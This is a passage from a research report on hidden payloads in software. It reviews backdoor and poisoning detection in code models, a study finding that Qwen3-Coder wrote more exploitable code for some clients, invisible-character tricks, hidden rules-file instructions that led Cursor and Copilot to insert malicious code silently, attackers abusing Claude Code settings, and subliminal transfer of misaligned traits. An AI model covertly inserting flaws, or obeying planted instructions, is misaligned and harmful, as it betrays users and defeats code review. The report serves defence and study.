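*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found that BAIT does badly on code models. Harmless code is full of standard phrases, and BAIT wrongly flags them as planted targets. For example, a model that has just written the word "month" may well go on to list the months whatever the prompt was. BAIT also misses real targets, because a model can write the same vulnerability with different variable names and file names each time. Even when given the correct first token, BAIT recovered the target in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models.

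Their alternative, CodeScan, also tries one token after another but compares the structure of the resulting code. It converts each output into an abstract syntax tree, which shows how the parts of a program fit together, and removes superficial differences. If the same structure recurs, a language model checks whether it contains a particular vulnerability. The structural comparison helps with the targets BAIT misses, and the vulnerability check rules out the list of months. The defender needs neither the trigger nor the weights, so CodeScan can work on a model that a company reaches only through an online service.

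Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 models, covering four kinds of attack and three classes of vulnerability, and its F1 score averaged about 0.98. F1 combines the share of poisoned models that a scanner finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. If a company used CodeScan to screen ordinary downloads, a smaller share of its alarms would be correct, because probably few of those models are poisoned.

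CodeScan also looks only for classes of vulnerability that the defender has chosen, using prompts the defender supplies where each might appear. This restriction is reasonable because attackers in this line of research have mostly used well-known vulnerabilities. But the researchers tested CodeScan on code completion, where a model continues a piece of code, so the score does not show how well it would work on an agent making changes across a whole project. Companies would still need to check the code a model writes, as they would with code from any other source.

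### Backdoors that nobody planted

A scanner can also find something that behaves like a backdoor in a model that nobody attacked. *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used trigger inversion on normally trained code models in 44 scenarios, covering defect detection, code search, summarisation and repair. The models included older, specialised ones such as CodeBERT and larger ones such as StarCoder and GPT-3.5. The paper reports that such "natural backdoors" were common and that the larger models had them too.

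A natural trigger might be a variable name that appeared mostly in harmless code during training. A model that looks for defects could learn to associate the name with safe code and then fail to flag a vulnerable function that contains it. Chen and colleagues identified bias in the training data as one cause and found that the training procedure made little difference. Natural backdoors were less effective than planted ones but harder to separate from normal inputs. They could also carry over to another model that shared the first model's fine-tuning data or architecture, or that was trained on its outputs.

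Unlearning, which trains a specific behaviour out of a finished model, was the only defence the researchers tried that worked consistently, but a defender has to find the behaviour first. Their scanner, ScanNBT, found a more varied set of natural triggers than the best earlier method, with similar effectiveness. The models they tested are well behind those that developers used in 2026, and most of the tasks involved understanding code, not writing new programs. Still, the study gives defenders a good reason not to treat a trigger as proof that an attacker planted it.

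### The Qwen3-Coder study

*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) presents a study of Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Hirundo, a company that modifies AI models, repeatedly asked the model to build the same web service, in which users sign up, log in and store a private secret. Hirundo changed only the phrase saying who the service was for. The model built 190 apps each for a US defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group, and 380 for a neutral client.

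Hirundo then ran the apps and attacked them with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark. An app counted as hackable only if an attack succeeded, which is stronger evidence than a static-analysis warning, since a warning may concern a flaw that nobody can exploit. Apps for the US contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than those for the Chinese one. Apps for the Hong Kong group were 28% more likely to let any user read everyone else's secrets. When the prompt also asked for secure code, the US contractor's apps were 27% more likely to be hackable than a neutral client's.

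These are relative increases. A Japanese news report, 三村 (2026), *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立*, gives the rates behind the 19% figure as 70% for the US contractor and 59% for the Chinese one, a gap of 11 percentage points. If both rates refer to all 190 apps, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 1 to 21 points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in 40.

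That result would normally be barely statistically significant, but Hirundo made several comparisons. It no longer passes the usual threshold after a standard correction for the three that Hirundo highlights. The test with the security instruction was smaller, with 70 apps for the US contractor and 140 for neutral clients, so a gap of less than roughly 14 points there could easily be due to chance.

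Still, noise is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because two other teams had reported similar results. Luria cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 27.2% of the time when a request mentioned Tibet and 19% of the time otherwise. The consultancy Booz Allen found that three of four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when told it was for the US government, with an increase of 130% for Qwen3-Coder. The studies found effects in the same direction but of different sizes, and the size may depend heavily on the task and on what counts as vulnerable.

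The results fit an unintended association at least as well as they fit deliberate sabotage. The model may have acquired such an association from biased data or from training on how to handle politically sensitive subjects. The evidence for intent is that the weaker code went to clients the Chinese government might want to harm. But 59% of the Chinese contractor's apps were hackable too, which would be odd if the sabotage were aimed at those clients. Zhang's planted backdoor, by comparison, worked about 92% of the time and left the model's other behaviour normal. The numbers still don't rule out intent, because a careful attacker might prefer a small effect that is easy to deny.

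Hirundo's strongest evidence about the cause is that all three gaps disappeared after it used unlearning to remove what it calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Hirundo concludes that the vulnerability was in the weights. That is plausible, but the result doesn't show how the vulnerability got there, because Chen and colleagues found that unlearning also removes associations that nobody planted. With 190 apps per client, even a fall from 11 points to zero could also be due to chance. Hirundo has a commercial interest in the result, since it offers this kind of modification.

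The most likely explanation is a modest, real association that nobody intended, though the evidence for that is not strong either. Generating about 700 apps per client would reduce the margin of error on the gap to around 5 points, but a larger sample of the same app would not settle the cause. Researchers would also need to try many different tasks and run the same prompts through models from outside China. Hirundo tested only two versions of Qwen3-Coder, so its experiment could not show whether other models also write weaker code when a prompt mentions a US defence contractor.

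## Can comments and configuration files carry hidden data or instructions?

Comments and configuration files can carry both hidden data and hidden instructions. Security researchers have hidden instructions for coding assistants in project files, and in November 2026 Google reported that suspected North Korean hackers had changed a coding agent's settings so that it fetched malware. Experiments also show that generated code can hold information no reader would see. There appears to be no public case of a coding agent smuggling out data this way.

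A software project contains a lot of text that never runs as part of the program, such as comments that explain the code, README files that introduce the project, and configuration files that control the developers' tools. A compiler, which translates source code into a program, ignores comments and never opens most of the other files. People tend to skim this text because a mistake in it won't break the program. A coding agent, however, reads it along with the user's request and cannot reliably tell a description of the project from an instruction.

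Many agents also load certain files automatically at the start of every session. Developers use them to record things like how to run the tests. An instruction someone plants there will reach every later session in the project, including those of colleagues and of strangers who copy the project. Agents can often edit these files too, so one session can leave instructions for the next, much as agents did with their public messages in the July 2026 incident. Google counts repository files, agent instructions, runtime settings and extension packages among the things that can influence what an agent trusts and executes.

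### Trojan Source

The best-documented way of hiding something in this kind of text is Trojan Source, which Boucher and Anderson disclosed in 2021. It uses invisible characters meant for mixing left-to-right scripts such as English with right-to-left ones such as Arabic. These characters change the order in which text appears on the screen, but not the order in which a compiler processes it. A reviewer could read every line carefully and still approve a different program from the one the compiler would build. *Trojan Source* demonstrates this in 12 languages, including C, Java, JavaScript and Python.

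They gave 19 companies and organisations 99 days to prepare before publishing. All 19 confirmed that they had received the warning, but only nine committed to releasing a patch. The main products ended up with quite different protections:

| Product | Response |
|---|---|
| GitHub | Warning banner; shows the invisible characters |
| Bitbucket | Shows the invisible characters |
| GitLab, Visual Studio Code | Show the invisible characters and possible look-alike letters |
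| Rust compiler | Stops with an error |
| GCC compiler | Warns by default |
| LLVM compiler project | Check in a separate tool, not in the compiler, to avoid slowing it down |
| Java | No change to the language; the team called it a problem for code editors |

The Java team's position has some logic, since the trick depends on how an editor displays the text. Boucher and Anderson preferred protection in compilers, which would cover everyone who builds the code, whatever editor they use. Their argument is stronger now that fewer people look at each change in an editor. But a compiler cannot protect files it never opens, including most of the files that instruct coding agents.

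Some critics said that programmers had known about the technique for years, according to TechTarget. eSecurity Planet's *‘Trojan Source’ a Threat to All Source Code, Languages* quotes a practitioner who said the disclosure makes no practical difference to anyone who does not review source code. Both objections are fair, but neither helps a project that relies on review. The same characters can also mislead someone supervising an agent. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) warns that a person may approve a different command from the one they see on the screen.

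Boucher and Anderson also looked for earlier uses of the technique. GitHub searched more than a billion commits from 2021 for suspicious uses of the characters and found 7,444, or fewer than one commit in 130,000. That is a far lower alarm rate than most security tools can achieve, yet 98.8% of the results were false positives. Many probably came from programming tools that inserted the characters clumsily. The remaining 1.2% used similar techniques, but none of the examples the researchers describe is a clear attack on a project. They include a security tool's own demonstration, deliberately obscured JavaScript, and public experiments by two recipients of the confidential warning. A separate search of every package ever submitted to Rust's public repository found no exploitation.

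The search could not produce a detection rate, because nobody knows how many attacks it missed. A program can find every instance of a character on its list, but it will miss techniques that are not listed. After the disclosure, for example, other programmers suggested a variant that used a different kind of invisible character. Boucher and Anderson also showed that look-alike letters from different alphabets could make two functions appear to have the same name. Detecting these letters requires a separate check.

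### Instructions that only the assistant reads

Trojan Source hid a program's real logic from people. In March 2025 the company Pillar Security showed that invisible characters could also hide instructions from people while leaving them readable to an AI model. Pillar put the instructions in rules files, which contain directions for how a coding assistant should work on a particular project. Developers often share these files or copy them from public collections. Two popular assistants, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, followed the hidden instructions and added malicious code without mentioning it to the user.

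Both vendors responded that users are responsible for reviewing the code an assistant suggests. But users see only the resulting code, not the hidden instruction that produced it. If the assistant was told to write a subtle flaw, they have to find that flaw among the accidental ones. In May 2025 GitHub started showing a warning on files that contain hidden text, which is more useful because it alerts users to the cause.

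Pillar demonstrated the method but did not measure how often assistants would obey such instructions over many attempts. There also appears to be no published figure for how often developers notice a malicious rules file. The method does not require invisible characters. A plainly worded instruction in a long file that nobody rereads may go unnoticed just as easily, and it would not trigger a warning about hidden characters.

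### Altered settings at cryptocurrency firms

The North Korean case involved real victims. The original account is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November. The attackers targeted cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe, and Reddy (2026), in *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware*, refers to multiple intrusions. Google calls the group MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, and it is also known as UNC1069, according to Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code* (2026). In an earlier Google investigation, *UNC1069 Targets Cryptocurrency Sector with New Tooling and AI-Enabled Social Engineering*, Inman and Hernandez (2026) describe the group as financially motivated and active since at least 2018.

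The attackers first posed as recruiters and invited people at the target companies to fake video-call sites, where they persuaded the victims to run a script that would supposedly fix a technical problem. EconoTimes' *Suspected North Korean Group Turned Claude Code Settings Into Malware Route* (2026) reports Google's finding that the attackers then altered the settings file for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the victims' repositories, and that a later Claude Code session fetched a backdoor called SOMBERMEME. The attackers also labelled their GitHub access tokens "Microsoft Copilot" to make them look like part of a normal AI tool.

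The attackers did not need a flaw in Claude Code. Cornelißen (2026), in *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration*, explains that the settings file can list commands for the program to run at certain moments, such as the start of a session. In its documentation, Anthropic encourages teams to store this file in the repository so that everyone has the same set-up. Anyone who can change the file can therefore run a command on the computer of every colleague who opens the project in Claude Code. Google did not say exactly which type of command setting the attackers used and published no technical details for recognising SOMBERMEME.

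If the attackers used this feature, as seems likely, the surrounding program ran the command from its settings without the AI model deciding anything. Training a model to ignore malicious instructions would protect at least partly against Pillar's attack, but not against this one. The attackers also didn't need to make the command invisible, because few people had a reason to check the file it was in. Neither EconoTimes nor Cornelißen reports how the command was discovered.

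The attackers already had access to internal repositories, so the altered file helped them spread and stay inside the company. Other attackers have used configuration files to get in. OffSeq's *North Korea-Linked Hackers Target Developers via Malicious VS Code Projects* describes a tactic, first seen in December 2025, in which attackers in a long-running campaign linked to North Korea persuaded developers to download projects whose editor settings delivered a backdoor. This tactic did not require AI. In another campaign, according to AI Productivity, 32 compromised packages with a combined 117,000 or so weekly downloads wrote malicious code into the Claude Code and editor settings of anyone who installed them. Deleting such a package would not necessarily remove the code it had added to those settings.

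Vendors have closed some of these routes. OffSeq's *Claude Code Flaws Exposed Developer Devices to Silent Hacking* reports that Anthropic patched flaws that let malicious configuration files compromise a developer's machine, after researchers at the security company Check Point demonstrated them. In October 2026, Digital Matters' *Claude Code Permission Modes* reported that Claude Code had begun to ignore a project setting that switched off its permission checks, so a downloaded project can no longer use that setting to bypass them. But many teams want to run commands from a shared settings file, and Cornelißen still described this feature as available after Google's report.

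Developers do not seem to check these files very carefully. Maldonado (2026), in *Credenciales de Claude Code filtradas en 1.122 repos públicos*, reports that the security company Apiiro found 1,379 passwords and other secrets in public copies of a related Claude Code file, which stores the commands a user has approved. Those leaks were accidental, so they are not hidden payloads, but developers who publish their own passwords without noticing could easily overlook a line that an attacker has added.

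### Information in the code itself

Human attackers already hide data in material that looks harmless. Researchers at the security company Socket discovered 26 malicious packages, published in February 2026, that relied on data concealed in posts on the text-sharing site Pastebin, according to SRA's *TIGR Threat Watch*. Two lines of open research help to answer whether AI-written code could also hold hidden data.

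Watermarking lets a company recognise text that its model wrote. A model often has several next words that would serve equally well. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) proposes tilting these choices slightly according to a secret key. Anyone with the key can then test whether the favoured words appear more often than they would by chance. If half of the possible words are favoured at each step, unmarked text has about a 1 in 35 chance of containing 60 or more favoured words in 100, but less than a one in a billion chance of containing 600 or more in 1,000. The test can therefore give a near-certain answer only when the file is long.

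Code is harder to watermark than prose because the rules of a programming language often leave only one correct next word. In *Who Wrote this Code?*, Lee and colleagues (2023) addressed this by watermarking only the places where the model had several plausible next words. The watermark records only that a certain model probably wrote the code, but it shows that working code has room for information that a machine can read and a person cannot see.

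The other line of research is on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded anything that was not a plain list, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

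Traits also transferred when the teacher wrote computer code, even though the researchers had used another model to remove any example with a subtle reference to the trait. Harmful traits could also transfer. When the teacher had become misaligned through training on insecure code, students trained only on its filtered numbers gave misaligned answers nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

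The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student started from the same base model. The researchers proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a small training step on a teacher's output moves a student with the same starting point towards the teacher. This suggests that the traits are encoded in patterns specific to one model's weights, not in a form that other models could decode. A student that saw the examples in its prompt, without being trained on them, did not pick up the trait.

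Subliminal learning is therefore a risk for a company that trains its next model on code written by the last one, not for an agent that reads a repository. Such training is realistic now that AI writes most of the new code at leading laboratories. Nobody in these experiments chose to send a message, and passing on a fondness for owls is very different from leaking a stolen password. But the experiments do show that inspecting each training example for suspicious content can miss something that affects the model.

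### What the defences remove

Projects should turn on warnings about invisible characters, which take little effort to enable. These warnings protect against the original Trojan Source attack and hidden text in rules files if someone sees them and acts on them. There appears to be no published measurement of how often reviewers do. *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible* (Boucher and Anderson, 2023) recommends that editors and code-hosting sites also flag look-alike letters from mixed alphabets. Neither kind of warning detects instructions written in ordinary visible English.

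Normalisation goes further by changing the text, at its simplest by removing invisible characters and converting others to a standard form. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) advises developers to compare the original with the normalised version and record what was dropped, because silently cleaning a file would destroy the evidence of an attack. It also recommends checking the raw text before a model processes it, since the model can be influenced by characters that never reach a later check.

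Normalisation can also apply to the code itself. If an author can write the same program in *n* ways, the choice between them can carry at most log₂ *n* bits of information. A tool that turned all *n* versions into one would reduce this to zero. A standard formatter makes spacing and line breaks uniform but doesn't change names, comments or the order of functions. A more aggressive tool could rename every variable, but the code would then be unpleasant to maintain, so it makes more sense to use such a tool on a copy, such as one used to train a model. No tool can reduce every pair of equivalent programs to the same form, because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave identically.

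Research on watermarks provides some evidence that normalising code can erase hidden data. *Is The Watermarking Of LLM-Generated Code Robust?* (Suresh et al., 2024) found that simple rewrites which preserved a program's behaviour could easily remove the marks, though this also makes it harder to prove where code came from. Subliminal learning seems fragile too. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi et al., 2025) reports that small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, were usually enough to suppress it. Neither paper gives a detection rate for deliberately hidden messages in code, and none appears to have been published. Normalisation would not provide one, since it can remove a message without revealing that it was there. It also leaves a latent backdoor intact, because the backdoor is part of the program's behaviour.

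Stripping comments removes any instructions or data they contain and can keep comments from swaying an AI reviewer. It doesn't affect rules files, READMEs, settings or text inside the program, such as error messages. Comments also explain why the code is written as it is, so a reviewer who never sees them loses useful information. A sensible compromise is to strip the comments from a copy used for checking and keep them in the project.

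The best protection for settings files is probably to treat them as code. Cornelißen recommends reviewing every change, naming an owner who must approve it, and searching the project's history for existing commands and who added them. SRA adds that developers should inspect these files before opening an unfamiliar project. A required approval might well have stopped the North Korean group's change, unless the attackers also controlled the approver's account. But this kind of review has no published detection rate either, and an approver who does not know what a setting does may accept it.

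A review of every file in a repository can miss an attack whose harmful part is elsewhere. *Agentic coding tools have access to everything they need for this* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a repository with no malicious code led Claude Code to run an attack while trying to fix an error. The dangerous command came from outside the repository, so a defender would have had to restrict what the agent could run or connect to.

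## How often do human reviewers catch deliberate concealment?

Nobody has measured how often human reviewers catch deliberately hidden code in working projects, and the most similar experiments are discouraging. Reviewers who were not told to think about security found between 3% and 65% of ordinary flaws, depending on the flaw. In a small 2026 study, none of 14 practitioners noticed a planted backdoor until the researchers told them there might be one. Linux maintainers did better in 2020, accepting none of three deliberately faulty changes, although the fault was not always the reason.

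### Underhanded programming contests

The oldest evidence comes from competitions. Binghamton University's *International contest asks hackers to write 'evil' code* (2015) traces them to the Obfuscated V Contest, which Daniel Horn set up in 2004 to question the security of electronic voting machines. That contest inspired Scott Craver, a computer security researcher at Binghamton, to start the Underhanded C Contest a year later. Similar contests followed for cryptography, JavaScript and blockchain contracts.

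Entrants in the Underhanded C Contest had about three months to solve a simple data-processing problem in code that looked innocent and straightforward but secretly did something else, such as miscounting votes or leaking information. The main goal was source code that "easily passes visual inspection by other programmers".

The rules required every entry to be malicious, so the judges knew that all of them were. They had to pick the best deception rather than find one malicious program among many benign ones, so the contests produced neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate.

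The Underhanded C Contest's published entries are also a selection. According to Wheeler, its website discusses the winners, the runners-up and a few others, and a request for the complete set had gone unanswered when the 2020 study appeared. Some other contests published all their entries, but even a complete set can't show how many entries an unsuspecting reviewer would have caught.

The contests show that a skilled programmer with time and a free choice of method can write code that looks right but misbehaves. Reviewers who know about such tricks can still miss them. Wheeler, who had entered the 2004 contest, opened one published sample in a code editor and overlooked the differences in colour that could have revealed the trick. Many winners of the cryptography contest relied on highly technical cryptographic weaknesses, and Wheeler concluded that specialists need to review such code in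 depth.

### Experiments with ordinary mistakes

In controlled experiments, researchers know where the flaws are and can count how many each reviewer finds. Most of these experiments have used ordinary, undisguised mistakes. In 2013, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common kinds. Nobody found all seven, and more experienced developers did not reliably do better. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so reviewers may have differed partly in how readily they reported a problem.

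Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them working developers, to review a code change of about 140 lines. They did not say the experiment was about security. Each participant got one of two versions. One was open to SQL injection, a well-known flaw that lets a user's input alter a database query. The other did not check the limits on a quantity, so a user could gain an unfair benefit by entering a negative number. Both flaws were fully visible in the change.

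After the first review, the researchers told participants that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. Sixty-six people had found their flaw the first time, another 20 found it after the warning, and the other 60 (41%) missed it both times.

Warning reviewers that a flaw definitely exists is unrealistic, because they wouldn't know that at work. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in *Less is More* (2022), in which 150 people reviewed a 160-line change containing two flaws. One flaw wrote private data to an error log, and the other protected passwords with an outdated algorithm. A control group received no special instructions, while a second group learned only that the researchers were interested in security issues.

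| Experiment | Flaw | Found without a prompt | Found with a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | SQL injection | 65% of 80 | 81% after a second look |
| 2021 | Unchecked quantity | 21% of 66 | 32% after a second look |
| 2022 | Private data in an error log | 3% of 33 | 46% of 41 |
| 2022 | Outdated password protection | 21% of 33 | 61% of 41 |

The short instruction roughly tripled the detection rate for the outdated password protection, which is a large gain. The 2022 paper summarises its result as an eightfold increase in the probability of finding a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the increase when the rates are this high. Two other groups received a security checklist as well as the instruction, and one of the checklists was tailored to the flaws in the code change. Neither group did significantly better than the group with the instruction alone.

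Many participants said they had been looking for something else. Some had focused on the code's structure or correctness, and three people in the 2022 control group did not think finding the vulnerability was part of their responsibility. A project can easily end up with several reviewers who each assume that someone else is responsible for security.

Adding reviewers helps less than one might hope. If each reviewer finds a flaw with probability *d*, and they succeed or fail independently, then the chance that at least one of *n* reviewers finds it is

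1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*.

To have a 90% chance of catching the flaw, a project would need ten reviewers at the 21% rate and three at the 61% rate. Real reviewers are not independent, because they tend to lack the same knowledge and make the same assumptions, so the true numbers are probably higher.

Both experiments are imperfect guides to how well reviewers catch hidden payloads. Participants were volunteers reviewing an unfamiliar project, with nothing at stake if they missed something. A maintainer who has worked on the same code for years might well do better. Every participant received a flawed change, so neither experiment could measure how often an alert reviewer would reject a clean one. But nobody had tried to hide these flaws, and reviewers still caught the kinds they were worst at finding only 3% and 21% of the time. An attacker could choose those kinds and disguise them too. Reviewers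 probably catch deliberate concealment less often than the ordinary mistakes in the table.

### Developers with a poisoned assistant

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested flaws planted in a deliberate attack. The researchers poisoned a coding model so that it suggested insecure code for certain tasks, then recruited 30 professional developers from three companies, 12 of them security experts. Ten used the model to generate whole snippets from a description, ten used it to complete code they were typing, and ten worked without an AI tool. The researchers told none of them that the model was poisoned. The application was supposed to store social security numbers securely, so the developers had some reason to think about security.

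The table shows how many developers in each group had each flaw in their code. One developer without a tool failed the encryption task, so that group's counts for the two encryption flaws are out of nine.

| Flaw in the finished code | No tool | Completion tool | Generation tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 4 of 9 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Weak encryption mode | 1 of 9 | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
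| SQL injection | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Unsafe system command | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

In the generation group, 33 of the 34 flaws came directly from the poisoned suggestions. But nine of the ten developers without any tool also wrote code open to SQL injection, so the attack made no visible difference for that flaw. Its clearest effect was on the encryption mode. The difference for the unsafe system command is less certain, because with groups of ten, chance alone would produce a gap of seven to two or larger about one time in 14.

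The experiment also had no group using a clean assistant. Some developers might have accepted insecure suggestions from an ordinary model too, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the poisoning from the effect of using a code generator at all. It still shows that professionals mostly did not notice a bad suggestion before using it.

Security experts did only somewhat better. The four in the generation group accepted the planted flaw 11 of 16 times, compared with 22 of 24 for the six other developers. The sample is too small to show how much expertise helps, but all four experts accepted at least one planted flaw.

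These developers were writing code rather than reviewing a colleague's, and the need to finish a task may have made them less critical. Oh and colleagues also surveyed 238 people, most of them students, and found that trust in an assistant depended mainly on whether its code worked. Only three mentioned security as a reason for distrust. The planted flaws did not stop the code from working, so functional tests would have given the developers no reason to doubt it.

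### A backdoor in unfamiliar code

The poisoned assistant suggested well-known kinds of insecure code. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) instead had reviewers examine code that researchers had written to conceal a backdoor. The 14 reviewers were machine-learning practitioners: ten PhD students, one master's student and three people working in industry. Each received four files that define how an AI model is built, with a clean and a backdoored version for each of two models. The backdoor made up about 1% to 1.5% of a backdoored file.

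In the first phase, participants had 15 minutes to choose their preferred version of each model and explain why. Nobody raised a security concern. Participants picked the backdoored version in 18 of 28 choices, for reasons such as coding style and apparent modularity.

The researchers then told participants that a backdoor might be present, described in general terms how it would behave, and gave them another five minutes. One participant found the backdoor in one of the two models, and nobody found the one in the other model. Several participants marked harmless code as suspicious instead.

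Briglia and colleagues warn that the sample is too small for broad statistical conclusions and present the results as qualitative evidence, not a measurement of detection rates. That caution is justified. Even if one in ten practitioners could spot such a backdoor unprompted, a group of 14 would include none of them nearly a quarter of the time. Participants also had only five minutes, which is very little for a security review, and most were students.

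The set-up favoured the reviewers in other ways. They had only four files to read, while someone checking a whole downloaded project would first have to work out where to look. They also had a clean version of the same code for comparison. Even so, a warning that helped many reviewers in the experiments by Braz and colleagues helped only one person here. A warning can make people look for a flaw they already know, such as SQL injection, but it doesn't teach them to recognise an unfamiliar one.

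### The "hypocrite commits" affair

In the best-known test on a real project, the reviewers did not know they were being tested. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used false identities to send deliberately faulty changes to Linux, the operating-system kernel that runs most servers and Android phones. They called these changes "hypocrite commits" because each appeared to improve the code but introduced a bug.

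The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) says that the researchers submitted four such changes. One turned out to be valid, and none got past review. The other three contained real bugs, but maintainers did not always reject them for those bugs, according to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*.

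The Linux Foundation's advisory board nevertheless concluded that the review process worked, because developers and maintainers had caught or ignored all the incorrect changes, according to Neowin's *Here is Linux Advisory Board's ruling on University of Minnesota's "hypocrite commits"*. Linux users are protected whatever the reason a bad change stays out, but an estimate of the detection rate should not count changes that maintainers ignored or rejected for another reason, since they did not detect the flaw. The attacker could address the stated objection and submit the change again.

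Reviewers had rejected the deliberate bugs in the first episode without always noticing them. The second episode was close to a false alarm. In April 2021, members of the same university sent five more changes, which the university says were sincere, though superfluous and of poor quality. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, believed that the deception had resumed and banned the whole university from contributing.

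The suspicion led to a much larger check of earlier reviews. The Linux Foundation Technical Advisory Board's *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021) describes itself as "an emergency re-review" of the university's contributions. Developers rechecked 435 changes that the project had already accepted. They found 349 that were correct, 39 that still needed fixing and 25 that later work had fixed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. The first reviewers had therefore accepted at least 64 faulty changes, about 15% of the total.

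Those faults were apparently accidental, and many may have had nothing to do with security. Still, the 64 faulty changes that passed ordinary review are better evidence of its reliability than the three that were stopped. The second reading found 39 problems that nobody had fixed in the meantime, which shows what closer attention can achieve. It also took a lot of labour, as the board thanked 85 developers for their help, according to a reader's comment under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021).

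Critics condemned the research mainly because the researchers experimented on people without their consent. The board also found that using false identities broke documented rules. In the discussion on LWN, one of the four researchers who had first complained about the study argued that wasting reviewers' time without their consent is harmful even if no bad code reaches users. Another reader thought the outrage was exaggerated, since companies routinely test their staff with fake phishing emails and a real attacker would never have published a paper. Others replied that companies authorise such tests in advance. The university apologised for what it called an "inappropriately designed" project.

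The affair makes similar experiments hard to justify, which is one reason there is so little direct evidence. A project's leaders could agree to a test in which selected reviewers know that planted changes may arrive during the year, and someone removes every planted change before release. This would respect consent, but knowing about the test would probably make the reviewers more alert than usual.

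### Warnings, expertise and workload

The strongest experimental evidence is for telling reviewers to think about security. A project can give that instruction for every change, but no experiment has tested whether it still works after a reviewer has read a hundred harmless ones. Accidental bugs could also distract a reviewer who takes the instruction seriously. In the 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues, eight people who missed the unchecked quantity said they had mistaken an unrelated bug for the vulnerability. Xia and Miller found that AI-written code appears to bring more security weaknesses into projects than human code does, so reviewers will often find a real problem and may stop looking before they reach a hidden one.

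The evidence on expertise is mixed. Two security engineers who tried the task before the 2022 experiment began found both flaws, while few participants without a prompt found even one. But in the study of the poisoned assistant, expertise gave only modest protection. In the 2021 experiment, people who had reviewed code more often in the past year were more likely to find the flaw, while years of professional experience made no significant difference. If regular practice helps, companies that hand routine review to AI may be weakening the skill they rely on for critical changes. This is a guess, since people who review often may differ in other ways.

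These experiments used short pieces of code that a reviewer could read in one sitting. None varied the size of the change, so they don't show how quickly detection falls as changes grow. Bodkin and colleagues found that reviewers write fewer comments per line than they did in early 2024. Few review comments are about security. Braz and colleagues cite research that put the share at about 1% in Chromium, the project on which Google's browser is based.

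If one person had spent 15 minutes on each of the 110 million pull requests that agents drafted on GitHub in September 2026, it would have taken 27.5 million hours, or a month of full-time work for about 170,000 people. The world has enough programmers for that, but the work is very unevenly spread. An account that merges 300 pull requests in a quarter produces almost five every working day, so a colleague would need well over an hour a day to give each one 15 minutes. No one in the study by Briglia and colleagues noticed a backdoor within 15 minutes. Chen and Stratton found that review times grew in firms that adopted coding agents, but larger changes or longer queues could explain that just as well as closer reading.

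Trust in the author is harder to study, because an experimenter cannot easily recreate a relationship built over years. The Minnesota researchers sent their faulty changes from unknown accounts, which maintainers had little reason to trust. A coding agent often works through an established developer's account, and colleagues who trust that developer may also trust code the developer has barely read. The re-review of the university's contributions suggests that a lot can go unnoticed while reviewers trust the contributor.

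Very productive accounts are a particular concern because other people formally review under 30% of their changes, as Bodkin and colleagues found. In the 2022 experiment, 61% of reviewers given only a security prompt found the outdated password protection, compared with 21% of those given no prompt. If reviewers noticed payloads at those rates, and a payload were equally likely to be in any of an account's changes, human review would catch at most about 18% of payloads with the prompt and 6% without it. These figures are illustrations based on an undisguised flaw, and reviewers would probably catch fewer well-hidden payloads. Prompting roughly triples the share caught, but on these assumptions even perfect reviewers would miss at least 70% of payloads, because they aren't asked to read the changes that contain them.

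## What do static analysis and testing catch?

Static analysis and testing are good at catching payloads that resemble known attacks or common mistakes. They do much worse when the code implements the wrong rule or activates only under a rare condition. In a 2026 comparison, the best scanner for malicious software packages found 94% of them, though most of the packages were not designed to avoid detection. In another 2026 study, six analysers for the Rust programming language each missed more than 90% of real vulnerabilities. Automatic checks can cover the many changes that nobody reads closely, but someone still has to deal with the false alarms.

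### How a static analyser works

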